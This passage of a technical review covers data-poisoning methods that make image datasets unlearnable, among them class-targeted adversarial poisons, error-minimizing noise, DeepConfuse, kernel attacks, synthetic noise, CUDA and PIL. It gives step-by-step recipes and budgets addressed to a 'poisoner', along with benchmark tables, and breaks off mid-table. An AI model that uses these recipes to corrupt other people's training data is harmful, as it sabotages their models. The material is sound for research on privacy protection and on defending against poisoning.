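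They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits both the ImageNet gap and the dependence on the starting point. A direct test, which they don't report, would be to deliberately perturb images from several classes toward the same wrong class and see whether the poison got weaker.

Class-targeted noise also worked when the poisoner controlled only a few people's pictures. In the WebFace test, it cut recognition of the protected people to 8%, versus 16% with Huang and colleagues' noise. The comparison is not quite fair because Fowl and colleagues computed their noise on a network trained on WebFace, whereas Huang and colleagues used a different collection.

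In 2026 Liu and colleagues reran the class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with the original code and found a weaker effect. With the usual flips and crops, their ResNet-18 scored 19.11% after training on the poisoned images, compared with 7.25% in the corresponding 2021 result and 91.45% after training on clean data. Without flips and crops, accuracy after training on the poisoned images rose to 35.90%, even though accuracy after training on clean data fell to 83.93%. Perhaps noise built to survive augmentation works best when the trainer uses augmentation, but Liu and colleagues don't test that. With CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, accuracy after poisoned training was 11.64%. The attack still works, but it may not reduce accuracy to single digits.

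### Features of the wrong class

Adversarial examples evidently don't spoil a new network's training just by being unlike clean images. Fowl and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations left accuracy at 90.52%.

Their own explanation builds on a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but that mean nothing to a human and that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained for accuracy uses whatever predicts the label, including these features. On this view, an adversarial perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat works by adding real cat features that people can't see.

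A variant of the earlier ship-and-frog example shows how this affects a new model. The first measurement still averages +2 in ships and −2 in frogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second now averages +0.3 in ships and −0.3 in frogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second alone classifies 99.9% of images correctly, so it is the better predictor, but a shift of 0.5 is enough to reverse the sign of its average.

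An untargeted attack with a budget of 0.5 moves both measurements towards the other class, so ships now average +1.5 and −0.2. A linear rule fitted to clean data gets only 20% of these shifted images right. A new rule fitted to the shifted images weights each measurement by its class average over its variance, as before, which gives $1.5/1 = 1.5$ and $-0.2/0.01 = -20$. It gets 99.4% of its training images right. On clean ships, however, the first measurement adds 3 to the total on average and the second subtracts 6. The total averages −3 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(-1.2)$, or 11.5%. The new rule gives the first measurement the correct sign, but it gives the second the wrong sign, and the second outweighs the first.

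Several of Fowl and colleagues' results look like this. Networks trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images labelled 99.99% of those images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation. For at least 93.8% of the training set, then, the poisoned network gets the perturbed picture right and the original wrong, and the two differ by no more than 8/255. That is the definition of an adversarial example, with the roles swapped. To the poisoned network, the photograph that came out of the camera is the attack. (It also suggests that adversarial training might help the trainer, since it teaches a network to give the same answer throughout the budget.)

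The network's mistakes also depend on which class the attack targets. If the poisoner pushes airplanes towards "cat" but leaves them labeled "airplane", a new network should learn that cat features mean "airplane" and call clean cats airplanes. Fowl and colleagues found that mistakes on clean test images did match the pattern of the attack. Accuracy can therefore fall below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the network has learned to give particular wrong answers.

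In the relabelling experiment, Fowl and colleagues kept the perturbed images but replaced each label with the one the surrogate assigned. A dog that the surrogate classified as a cat was now labelled "cat". Clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the new labels were the surrogate's full list of probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top choice. Nearly every label in this training set would look wrong to a person, yet a network trained on it recognizes most ordinary pictures. Relabelling doesn't help a real trainer, because it requires the surrogate, and Fowl and colleagues point out that training a surrogate requires clean data, which the trainer lacks.

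Part of that recovery may have another cause. The surrogate learned from correctly labelled images, so even its wrong answers can reveal some of what it learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on *unaltered* images that were all mislabelled and found that it generalized to the normal test set. Fowl and colleagues checked for this effect by having the surrogate label SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and training a new network on the result. The network scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10, well below 75.69% but three times chance. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so more similar images might have produced a higher score. The control shows that surrogate labels on arbitrary images don't fully explain the recovery, but how much of it is due to planted features remains uncertain.

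In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues took the class-targeted images with the surrogate's labels and removed every picture of a cat. The only images labelled "cat" were now airplanes pushed towards "cat", yet the trained network still recognized clean cats. It failed on frogs and tended to classify them as trucks. The removed cats had been the only images labelled "frog", and the training set still contained frogs that had been pushed towards "truck" and labelled "truck". The network had therefore learned something from the visible frogs too, so the planted features evidently compete with the visible object rather than simply replacing it.

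The perturbations may also add something less exotic than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argues that a perturbation can contain faint traces of the robust features that people use. For example, a picture of a dog might turn slightly bluer as it is perturbed toward "airplane" (Nakkiran's illustration, below). In one version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, Goh finds that such features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This changes little for the poisoner, because a faint patch of sky in an image labeled "dog" is as misleading as a pattern nobody can see.

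### Some adversarial examples make poor poisons

A sharper objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that fool one particular network and contain no features that another could learn. His attack pushes the image towards a wrong class for the network under attack, while ten other networks pull it back towards the correct label:

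$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, g(y)) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} L(\theta_j, x + \delta, y)$$

The ten networks $\theta_j$ are ResNet-18s trained on the same data from different random starting points, so the perturbation has to exploit some property of $\theta$ that the others lack. It fooled $\theta$ 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD with the same budget fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

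He then trained new networks on both kinds of image, using the target class as the label, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. A poisoner would keep the correct label instead. But if $g$ moves every class one place along, the training sets with target labels and with correct labels differ only in the names of the classes, so renaming the outputs of a network trained on one gives a network trained on the other. Nakkiran uses this argument in an addendum to show that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment already implied an availability attack. An attacker who alters every training image could make a network give the shifted label 43.7% of the time, and could choose which classes it confuses. The addendum appeared two years before Fowl and colleagues' paper, and Yu and colleagues credit both.

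With the same renaming, we can use Nakkiran's results to estimate how strong a poison each kind of image would be. These estimates are inferences, because he did not train on the poisons themselves.

| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy it would leave as a poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferring, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 75.9% |
| Non-transferring, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 70.8% |
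| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 27.3% |

The attacks in the $L_2$ rows could change an image by up to 2.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. A change limited to 8/255 per value can reach only about 1.74 on that measure, so the $L_2$ attacks were allowed a larger overall change.

All four attacks fool their own surrogate network almost every time, yet as poisons they would leave a classifier with 27% to 76% accuracy. Success against the surrogate is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a poison will work. Transfer to a new network is a much better predictor, at least across these four attacks, where more transfer always goes with lower accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues, replying to Nakkiran, said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that his examples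 fit the link they had already found between how well adversarial examples transfer and how much a new network can learn from them.

Nakkiran's results bear on the disagreement between Huang and Fowl. The PGD attack took only ten steps and fooled the network 99.6% of the time, so a test-time attacker would have had little reason to continue. Used as poison, the resulting images would leave a classifier with about 40% accuracy, whereas Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack left 7.25% after 250 steps. The training set-ups differ, but it seems likely that the extra steps strengthen the wrong-class pattern long after the surrogate has begun to misclassify the image. Still, ten steps with a consistent target would already remove more than half of the accuracy. Huang and colleagues' twenty steps were therefore not too few in themselves, and part of what their noise lacked may have been a consistent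 wrong class for each label.

### What to change in the test-time attack

A poisoner can reuse the PGD step, the budget and the fixed network from an ordinary adversarial attack. Because the network stays fixed, Fowl and colleagues could process ImageNet in batches of 25,000 to save memory without affecting the result. The poisoner also doesn't need to guess the trainer's exact architecture. Five different networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise computed on a ResNet-18 reached between 6.11% and 10.98% accuracy.

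The attack should use more steps, and the target should be a fixed permutation of the classes unless there are very few of them. The choice of loss also matters, because a perturbation that works at test time may not work as poison. Fowl and colleagues tried the Carlini-Wagner loss, a standard alternative that pushes the score of some wrong class above that of the right one, and it left a ResNet-18 at 48.40% accuracy. Another loss, which made the surrogate's internal features as large as possible without steering them towards any class, left accuracy at 83.26%. This is about what one would expect if the poison depends on features of a particular wrong class.

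A poisoner should pick a surrogate that is easy to fool, which may surprise someone used to test-time attacks. Fowl and colleagues tried five ordinary networks, and even the worst surrogate, VGG19, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.53%. When they used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, accuracy was 81.79%. Such a network has learned to ignore fragile features, so an attack on it gains little by adding them.

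This takes a lot of computing. Fowl and colleagues report that a typical CIFAR-10 experiment takes about six hours on four graphics cards, including training the surrogate, and that using a ready-made surrogate and a single starting point would cut this to roughly an eighth. Liu and colleagues timed their run at 40,140 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per tiny image. Before releasing the perturbed images, the poisoner should also train at least one new network on them and test it on clean images, because the surrogate's mistakes are a poor predictor of the result.

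## Craft perturbations for a training run

Fowl and colleagues use a fixed surrogate, so their method does not model the training run that the poison is meant to spoil. Some methods do model it, either by training a surrogate together with the noise or by using a formula in place of the run. Others craft the noise without a neural network, giving each class a pattern that any network is likely to learn.

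### Error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues compute perturbations that make the training images easier for the surrogate. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The surrogate's parameters $\theta$ and the perturbations $\delta_i$ both lower the same loss, so this is a "min-min" problem. (Adversarial training has a maximum where the inner minimum stands.)

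A network learns from an image only if the image produces a gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability it gives that class. At $p = 0.10$ the gradient is −0.90, and at $p = 0.99$ it is −0.01, which is 90 times smaller in magnitude. Noise that brings $p$ close to 1 therefore leaves almost no gradient for the network to learn from.

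This is why the sign of the PGD step is reversed. For the earlier pixel with a red value of 120 and a positive gradient entry, the step now lowers the value instead of raising it. Huang and colleagues use a step of a tenth of the budget, or 0.8 brightness levels, which takes the value to 119.2. If the gradient entry stays positive, the value reaches 112, the edge of the budget, after ten steps.

To make sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10, the poisoner needs all the clean images with their labels and an untrained ResNet-18. The procedure is a loop:

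1. Train the surrogate for ten steps, one batch each, on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed, go through the whole dataset, and take 20 reversed PGD steps on each image, clipping to the budget.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise go back to step 1.

For class-wise noise, each image contributes only one step, and these steps add up to a single perturbation shared by the class. Huang and colleagues chose one step per image so that the noise would not overfit to particular images. They used a fifth of the training images and stopped when the error reached 10%.

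They say the surrogate's training has to be kept short but don't explain why in detail. A likely reason is that a well-trained surrogate already recognizes frogs, so noise that lowers its loss would strengthen real frog features, which would help the trainer. After ten steps, a network has learned very little about frogs. Its loss falls when the noise matches whatever arbitrary pattern it currently associates with "frog", and the next ten training steps strengthen that association.

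Huang and colleagues estimated that generating sample-wise noise takes about 60% as much computation as an ordinary training run, and class-wise noise about 10%. One sample-wise round takes 20 steps on each of 50,000 images, or a million gradient computations, while their 60-pass training run takes three million. The 60% figure therefore allows only about two rounds. Yu and colleagues later timed the whole procedure at about 3,500 seconds, and Liu and colleagues at 1,650.

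On CIFAR-10, both sample-wise and class-wise noise left a ResNet-18 with less than 20% accuracy. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20% with sample-wise noise and from 76.52% to 2.70% with class-wise noise. However, the noise budget for ImageNet was 16/255, twice the usual one.

Small gradients don't fully explain why the attack works. The noise gives images a low loss on the surrogate, but the trainer's new network starts with a high loss on every image, perturbed or not. The network has to learn something to lower that loss, and the attack works only if the noise is easier to learn than the picture.

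### DeepConfuse looks one training step ahead

Researchers who use error-minimizing noise don't optimize directly for high loss on clean images, but hope to get it as a side effect. Feng and colleagues do optimize for it in their method, DeepConfuse, but shorten the training run inside that optimization.

A second network, the generator $g_\xi$, takes an image and returns its noise. Training optimizes the generator's parameters $\xi$ instead of a separate perturbation for every image. The generator's last layer multiplies a tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, by $\epsilon$, so the noise can't exceed the budget.

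Suppose that the surrogate classifier has reached parameters $\theta_i$ partway through its training. DeepConfuse takes one trial step on perturbed images and then measures the loss on clean ones:

$$\theta' = \theta_i - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, x + g_\xi(x), y), \qquad \text{then raise } L(\theta', x, y) \text{ by changing } \xi$$

For a small learning rate $\eta$, the clean loss after this step is approximately

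$$L(\theta', x, y) \approx L(\theta_i, x, y) - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, x, y) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, x + g_\xi(x), y)$$

Only the last factor depends on the noise, so the generator has to make the perturbed image's gradient point away from the clean image's. If the two gradients are at right angles, a training step on the perturbed image doesn't help the classifier with clean images, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the classifier worse on them.

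Updating the classifier and the generator in turn, batch by batch, did not converge, so Feng and colleagues split each trial into two passes. In the first, they train a new classifier from random weights on the current perturbed images and save its parameters at every step. In the second, they go back through the saved parameters, taking the trial step and adjusting the generator at each one. A version that uses less memory avoids saving the parameters by training a copy of the generator alongside the classifier, then replacing the generator with that copy at the end of the trial.

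DeepConfuse took 500 trials, each of which trained a classifier. That is a lot, but DeepConfuse updates the generator once for every training step, whereas the exact two-level objective gives only one gradient per run. The surrogate was also small, with five convolutional layers. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of 28.77% reported earlier is an average over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. On the two-class ImageNet task, the average was 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the standard deviation was 11.2 points, so a poisoner should not rely on a single run.

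A poisoner can also choose which mistakes the trained classifier makes. To make it label cats as dogs, the poisoner replaces the correct label "cat" with "dog" in the clean loss and adjusts the generator to lower that loss instead of raising it.

### Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks use a formula

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replace the training run with a calculation. It relies on a theoretical result about very wide networks. As a network gets wider, each parameter needs to move less during training, and the output becomes nearly a linear function of the parameters. One can then predict the trained network from a table of similarities between images, the neural tangent kernel:

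$$K(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}_\theta \big[ \nabla_\theta f(x_i; \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j; \theta) \big]$$

The average is over random starting weights. A large entry means that a training step on $x_j$ also changes the output on $x_i$ a lot. If training minimizes the squared error, the average prediction on a set of validation images after time $t$ is

$$\bar{f} = K^{V,D} \, \big(K^{D,D}\big)^{-1} \big( I - e^{-\eta K^{D,D} t} \big) \, Y^{D}$$

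Here, $K^{D,D}$ contains the similarities among the perturbed training images, $K^{V,D}$ those between validation and training images, and $Y^D$ the training labels. As $t$ grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero, which corresponds to training until the model fits the labels perfectly.

The poisoner no longer has to solve the lower level of the two-level problem, so no network needs training. They pick a value for $t$, compute $\bar{f}$, measure its loss on clean validation images, and move the training images up the gradient of that loss, applying the usual projection.

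This takes a lot of computation because the kernel has one entry for every pair of training images, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) cite a time of 5.2 hours, compared with about half an hour for error-maximizing noise in the same set-up. Yuan and Wu report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 92% to 33%, a smaller drop than error-minimizing noise achieves.

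### Noise that needs no neural network

Yu and colleagues generate noise without looking at the images. Their algorithm needs only the number of classes, the number of images in each class, the image size and a limit on the size of the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows.

The algorithm draws 25 random numbers from a normal distribution and multiplies them by a random matrix specific to the image's class. It then adds the coordinates of one corner of a 25-dimensional cube, with a different corner for each class. The resulting 25 numbers form a 5-by-5 grid, and each fills a block of 8 by 8 pixels, giving a 40-by-40 pattern. The algorithm crops this pattern to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces its amplitude and adds it to the image. Each image gets its own noise, but the noise for a class clusters around the same corner.

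The blocks are essential. When Yu and colleagues instead generated a separate number for each pixel value, networks trained with random crops and flips still reached high clean accuracy. A crop that shifts the picture by a pixel or two misaligns fine-grained noise but hardly changes a block 8 pixels wide.

Computing the noise takes less than three seconds without a graphics card, and a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 13.54% accuracy. In the WebFace test, the network recognized the 50 protected people 13.6% of the time, slightly less often than with error-minimizing noise. The poisoner needed no other face pictures.

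The budget, however, is an $L_2$ limit of $\sqrt{3072} \cdot 6/255$, or about 1.30. This is below the 1.74 possible under the usual cap of 8/255 per value, but individual values may exceed that cap.

Autoregressive noise also gives each image its own pattern while following a rule for the class. An autoregressive process computes each new value as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones. Suppose the rule for frogs is that each new value is half the sum of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 2, the sequence continues 3, 2.5. Starting from −6 and 2, it continues −2, 0. The sequences look unrelated, but in both, subtracting half the sum of the previous two values from each new value gives zero. In an image, the earlier values are neighbouring pixels already filled in. A convolutional network's small filters compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so the network can easily learn a filter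 that detects the rule.

CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable datasets) blurs images instead of adding noise to them. It draws a random filter for each class and applies it to every image in that class, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. All frogs are blurred in one way and all ships in another, so the trainer's network can learn the type of blur instead of the object.

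The original CUDA's effect depends on having no fixed perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues measured an average change of about 22/255 on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on those images scored 24.74%, but when they clipped the changes to 8/255, it scored 87.45%, close to the 91.45% for clean data. CUDA may suit a poisoner who doesn't mind visible blurring, but its published results don't show how well it works within the usual budget.

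### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

Liu and colleagues' method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), goes back to using a surrogate, but a very simple one. The surrogate is a linear classifier $f$ that, for each class, multiplies every colour value by a weight and adds up the results. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 × 10 = 30,720 parameters.

They first train this classifier on the clean images for 30 iterations. They then hold it fixed and take 30 signed gradient steps on each perturbation, starting from random noise, to lower a loss with two parts:

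$$\lambda \, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta), y\big) + (1 - \lambda) \, L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x - \delta), u\big)$$

The first part is the cross-entropy of the perturbation alone. It is low when the linear classifier can tell the correct label from $\delta$ without seeing the picture. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities for $x - \delta$ are from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. It is low when the released picture tells the linear classifier nothing. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9. (Their main text gives a step size of 8/255 and their appendix 8/2550. The smaller one makes more sense, since a step of 8/255 would cross half the allowed range at once.)

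The poisoner subtracts the perturbation and releases $x - \delta$. Because $f$ is linear, $f(x - \delta) = f(x) - f(\delta)$. The perturbation raises the score of the correct class, so subtracting it lowers that score. In this respect PIL resembles the untargeted adversarial poison more than error-minimizing noise. The surrogate gives the released frog image a lower "frog" score, and a new network learns to associate the subtracted pattern with "frog".

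Almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from the first part of the loss. With the usual flips and crops, a ResNet-18 reached 90.71% accuracy when Liu and colleagues used only the second part ($\lambda = 0$) and 13.12% when they used only the first ($\lambda = 1$). They describe the method as insensitive to $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.9, but accuracy fell from 38.57% to 15.98% over that range. The second part mainly makes the results more consistent when the trainer uses other kinds of augmentation.

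It may also help to keep the noise private. With $\lambda = 1$, the image no longer appears in the loss, so all images of a class would probably end up with nearly the same perturbation.

Liu and colleagues compared PIL with other methods, including self-ensemble protection, on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the usual flips and crops. Self-ensemble protection computes noise on several versions of a surrogate model saved during one training run.

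| Method | What the noise is computed with | Time in seconds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.45% |
| Synthetic noise | Random numbers | 2.5 | 23.92% |
| CUDA, clipped to 8/255 | A random filter per class | 9.1 | 87.45% |
| PIL | A linear classifier | 40.5 | 12.87% |
| Error-minimizing noise | A network trained with the noise | 1,650 | 24.82% |
| Autoregressive noise | A rule per class | 15,230 | 17.57% |
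| Self-ensemble protection | Saved versions of a network | 26,780 | 8.94% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | A fixed, trained network | 40,140 | 19.11% |
| Neural Tangent Generalization Attack | A kernel | Not timed | 30.22% |

PIL took 41 seconds, compared with about 40,000 for the adversarial poison, and left the trained classifier less accurate. The factor of 1,000 probably overstates the difference in speed. Yu and colleagues timed the adversarial poison at about 4,100 seconds, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite half an hour for error-maximizing noise. These timings come from different graphics cards and perhaps different numbers of random starting points, a setting that greatly affects how long the attack takes. Even half an hour, though, is more than 40 times as long as PIL takes.

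Differences of a few points in the last column mean little, because PIL scored 12.87% in this comparison and 15.98% at the same setting in the test of $\lambda$. Synthetic noise did much worse here than in Yu and colleagues' results, where it scored 13.54%, possibly because Liu and colleagues used a smaller budget, which they describe as 1 rather than 1.30.

### Class-wise or sample-wise noise

Class-wise noise takes less computation to make and is usually stronger, partly because a shared pattern is effective in itself. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise stops a network from learning useful features if every image of a class carries the same noise. Random noise that differed from image to image had no such effect. The shared random noise takes about 15 passes over the data to work, however, so a trainer who stops before then gets a usable classifier. With error-minimizing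 noise, accuracy stayed low throughout training.

As described earlier, a single clean original can expose class-wise noise for the whole class. A poisoner can limit the damage by preparing several sets of noise. When Huang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image one of two class-wise perturbations at random, accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single set. As more sets are added, the noise gradually becomes sample-wise.

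The noise also doesn't have to cover the whole image. A class-wise patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, held accuracy to 19.19% even though its position varied from image to image. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels was too small, and accuracy was 87.23%.

With synthetic or autoregressive noise, one leaked original reveals only the noise on that image. But the noise on all images of a class follows one rule, so a trainer with several originals could try to work out that rule.

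### The whole dataset or one image at a time

Sample-wise error-minimizing noise is hard to use on a platform that receives pictures continuously, because generating it requires all the images at once. The kernel method has the same problem because $K^{D,D}$ links every training image to every other.

The other methods can handle new images, but they differ in what the poisoner must prepare. PIL and the adversarial poison need clean labelled data once, to train the surrogate, and can then process each image separately. Synthetic noise, autoregressive noise and CUDA need no data, but the poisoner must store the settings for each class (a corner and matrix for synthetic noise, a rule for autoregressive noise, a filter for CUDA) and reuse them for later images.

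DeepConfuse's generator takes a long time to train, but it can then perturb each new image in a single pass. Feng and colleagues have some evidence that this works for images the generator was not trained on. They ran the generator on test images and gave the poisoned classifier only the resulting noise. The classifier predicted the correct class 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the noise for new images followed the same pattern as the noise in the training set.

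A poisoner without the trainer's data can also compute noise on a substitute dataset. Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise from ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and added it to CIFAR-10. They matched each CIFAR-10 class by eye to the most similar ImageNet class, such as zebra for horse, ox for deer, and Siamese cat for cat. Three different networks trained on the result reached around 10% accuracy, although they learned something useful in the first pass through the data.

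The trainer may also use different classes from the poisoner. To test one such case, Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise noise for ships within CIFAR-10 and added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. The network recognized up to 60% of clean ships early in training but failed on them by the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that ships share features with other classes in CIFAR-100, which the network could learn from clean pictures.

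### Unknown and pretrained networks

The noise usually remains effective when the network architecture changes. Huang et al. and Yu et al. both trained the same four types of network on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Only the error-minimizing noise was crafted using a surrogate model, a ResNet-18.

| Clean accuracy after training | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
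| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 29.00% | 19.93% | 18.89% | 20.25% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 16.93% | 16.42% | 13.45% | 14.71% |
| Synthetic | 28.3% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 10.6% |

VGG-11, an older and simpler design, was the most resistant in every row. It stood out just as clearly with synthetic noise, so a mismatch with the surrogate can't be the whole reason. PIL reduced five networks to accuracies between 12.77% and 20.32%, although its surrogate, a linear classifier, has hardly anything in common with them. Feng and colleagues also reported poor accuracy for random forests and support vector machines trained on their perturbed handwritten digits, but they used a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range.

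Hapuarachchi and Xiong argue that the kernel method should have an advantage because it models wide networks in general, while noise made with one surrogate may not transfer. Their own experiment doesn't support this, since the kernel method's noise lowered accuracy less than noise from two methods that each rely on a single surrogate architecture. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 55.32% with the kernel method, 40.21% with DeepConfuse and 30.76% with error-minimizing noise.

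All the attacks in that experiment were weaker than in the original papers. Synthetic noise left the network at 47.30% accuracy, against 14.9% for the ResNet-50 that Yu and colleagues trained, and error-maximizing noise left it at 76.56%. This may well be because the network was pretrained, so it had useful features before it was trained on any noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong don't compare it with the same network trained from scratch, so other differences in the set-up could also be responsible. But many trainers start from a pretrained network, so a poisoner should include one in any test.

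### Training without labels

The accuracies above all come from networks trained with labels. A trainer can instead use contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize two altered versions of the same picture. The trainer crops and recolours image $i$ in two ways, and the network turns the results into lists of features, $z_i$ and $z_i'$. A common loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(s(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}$$

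where $s$ measures similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and $j$ runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is low if the two versions have similar features and other images have different ones.

The label $y$ doesn't appear in this formula, so a link between noise and label doesn't directly help the network. Class-wise noise helps a little, because images with different noise can't be the same picture. But in a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, each image shares its class and noise with about 25 others, and the network can only tell these apart by their content. Class-wise noise should therefore do less damage here than in ordinary training. Sample-wise noise could identify each picture, but only if enough of it survives the cropping and recolouring.

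The trainer uses labels only at the end, to fit a classifier to the finished features. If the labelled images are poisoned and the features capture the noise, it could still mislead this classifier. A trainer with a few clean labelled images can avoid this.

In principle, a poisoner can adapt the min-min loop by using the contrastive loss for both the surrogate and the noise, with the same cropping and recolouring inside the loop. Noise made for ordinary training may not carry over, so the poisoner would need to test it. In 2026 Hapuarachchi and Xiong still listed the kernel method's effect on learning without labels as a question for future research.

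## Find out what the network learned from the perturbed images

A low score on clean images doesn't show why a network failed. It may have learned nothing but the noise, or it may have learned a good deal about ships and frogs but attached the wrong labels. The difference matters to an owner who wants to keep photographs out of a model, because in the second case the model contains information from the photographs and a trainer may be able to repair it with little extra work. Most tests that distinguish these cases need either the noise itself or some clean images, so the poisoner is better placed to run them than the trainer.

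### Fit a linear model to the noise

Yu and colleagues subtract each clean image from its perturbed version to isolate the noise, and give the noise the label of its image. They then fit a linear classifier to the labelled noise and measure its accuracy. It correctly classified 100% of the noise from DeepConfuse, the kernel method, error minimization and the class-targeted adversarial attack, and 91.5% of the noise from the untargeted attack. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 49.9%.

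The number of weights alone doesn't explain a score of 100%. With 3,072 values per image, a linear rule can usually match arbitrary two-way labels for only about 6,000 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The surrogate's architecture doesn't seem to explain the score either. The surrogates used ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear, but simple models still fitted the noise easily when Yu and colleagues replaced these units with smooth ones.

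Yu and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to shortcuts, which are simple patterns that predict the labels in the training data but are missing from ordinary test images. Some shortcuts arise by accident, as when a network learns to recognize cows by the grass behind them and then misses a cow on a beach. A poisoner creates one on purpose by adding noise to the training images. Once the network can lower its loss by using that noise, training does little to make it learn what a cow looks like.

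Yu and colleagues made linearly separable noise without using any pictures, and it worked as a poison. This is better evidence that separability causes the damage than its presence in five attacks, which doesn't prove causation. But separability isn't always enough, since the per-pixel version of this noise stopped working under random crops and flips.

Perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to make a dataset unlearnable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of linear separability on eleven unlearnable datasets. A linear model reached nearly 100% training accuracy on every kind of perturbation except autoregressive noise, where it reached 39.58%, less than the 53.88% it reached on clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise classified only 13.77% of clean images correctly.

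The earlier example of an autoregressive rule suggests why. A filter that subtracts half the sum of the previous two values from each new one gives zero on frog noise. Suppose that for ships each new value is *minus* half the sum. Starting from 4 and 2, the next value is −3, and the frog filter gives −6. Starting from −4 and −2, the next value is 3, and the filter gives +6. Frogs are at zero with ships on both sides, so no single threshold on the filter's output can separate them. A two-layer convolutional network can separate them by ignoring the output's sign. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable". That is probably right, but harder to test, because what counts as simple depends on the network.

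The test also has two limitations. First, it ignores the size of the noise. Shrinking every perturbation to a tenth of its size would leave the noise just as separable, although changes of less than one brightness level would mostly be lost when the images are saved. Second, class-wise noise passes almost by definition, since the linear model has only ten patterns to tell apart.

More importantly, a trainer only ever gets the noise as part of a picture. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to whole perturbed images, it still reached 100% with error-minimizing and synthetic noise. It reached only 62.40% with the class-targeted adversarial poison and 31.48% with the kernel method's noise, the latter well below the 53.94% for clean images in that test. Small networks seem to have the same trouble finding the pattern. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues,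 2026) reports that a fully connected two-layer network trained on images with adversarial poison scored 55.78% on clean images, against 56.15% after clean training. A ResNet-18 trained on the same kind of poison scored 11.21%. If the poison worked only through a linear shortcut, the small network's accuracy should have dropped sharply too.

### Put the noise on other images

A more direct test is to combine a picture of one class with the noise of another and see which determines the network's prediction. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) did this with four datasets in which each class has its own noise pattern or rule. One of these, One-Pixel Shortcut, sets one pixel to a fixed colour, with a different pixel or colour for each class. Another, Regions-4, adds a class pattern of four flat squares. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset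 and then applied class noise to test images in three ways. If the network's predictions depend only on the noise, its accuracy should be 100% with the noise of the image's own class, 0% with that of the next class, and 10% with that of a random class.

| Noise added to the test image | CUDA | One-Pixel Shortcut | Autoregressive | Regions-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
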